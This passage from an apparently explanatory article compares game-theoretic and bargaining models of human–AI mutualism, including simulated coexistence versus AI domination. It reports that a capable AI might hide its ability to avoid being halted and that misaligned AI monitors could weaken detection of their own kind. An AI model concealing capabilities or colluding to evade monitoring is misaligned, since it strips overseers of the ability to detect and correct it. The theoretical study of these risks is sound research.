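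Lo and Zhao say that these figures are not probabilities of real outcomes. The model requires a record of failures in which instances are lost unless someone restores them. They have no such record, so even the value of *p* is a guess. The model's useful results are the directions of its effects, which hold across all parameter values. More accurate targeting and larger rewards favour helpful systems, and self-repair works against them.

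### Rival models of mutualism

Other recent models leave out shared failures. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) uses game theory to study how a user and a machine influence each other. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models whole societies with equations that link human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict. Of the simulations run from a grid of starting points, 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in domination by AI, and 7 percent in a state with little benefit to either side. Removing governance led to domination, while too much governance held back AI development without producing much benefit.

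Chakraborty's model contains no variants that differ in how many copies they leave, so it cannot show whether helpful AI systems would outcompete harmful ones. In its general form, the model assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises a score for coexistence, which makes its proofs of stability less informative. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements of real societies.

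The stronger rival is the bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which is used to work out when people would be better off than they were before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In the form of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that does not care about people will give up that much only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without people's help, or if people can impose a comparable loss on it. The AI's capability does not affect the first condition, because it raises the AI's output with and without people in the same proportion.

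The AI in Mohseni's model can act strategically, unlike the AI in Lo and Zhao's. For example, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its ability even if it is well disposed towards them. In both models, the main danger is that the AI's dependence on people stops protecting them before the AI is fully independent. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, whereas Butler had hoped that machines would look after people as people look after horses.

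The models also give similar results about selection. In Mohseni's version, variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves nothing to people spreads unless the average sanction on it is at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up. If aligned variants leave people 10 percent and monitors catch half of the others, the monitors must take at least 20 percent of the resources of those they catch. This is close to Lo and Zhao's condition, which uses reward instead of punishment and requires targeted rewards to make up for what helpers give up.

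Mohseni adds that if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, misaligned variants weaken detection as they spread. Suppose monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants when these are very rare, and take 40 percent of their resources. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI that no longer depends on people would harm them. Mohseni accepts that an AI that needs nothing from people and wants nothing they have could leave them alone, and people would then keep what they had before. The argument that they would lose it depends on the AI wanting the same land, energy and materials. Mohseni expects this if the AI's goals have no limit, but neither bargaining theory nor the biology of mutualism can show whether its goals will be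 unlimited.
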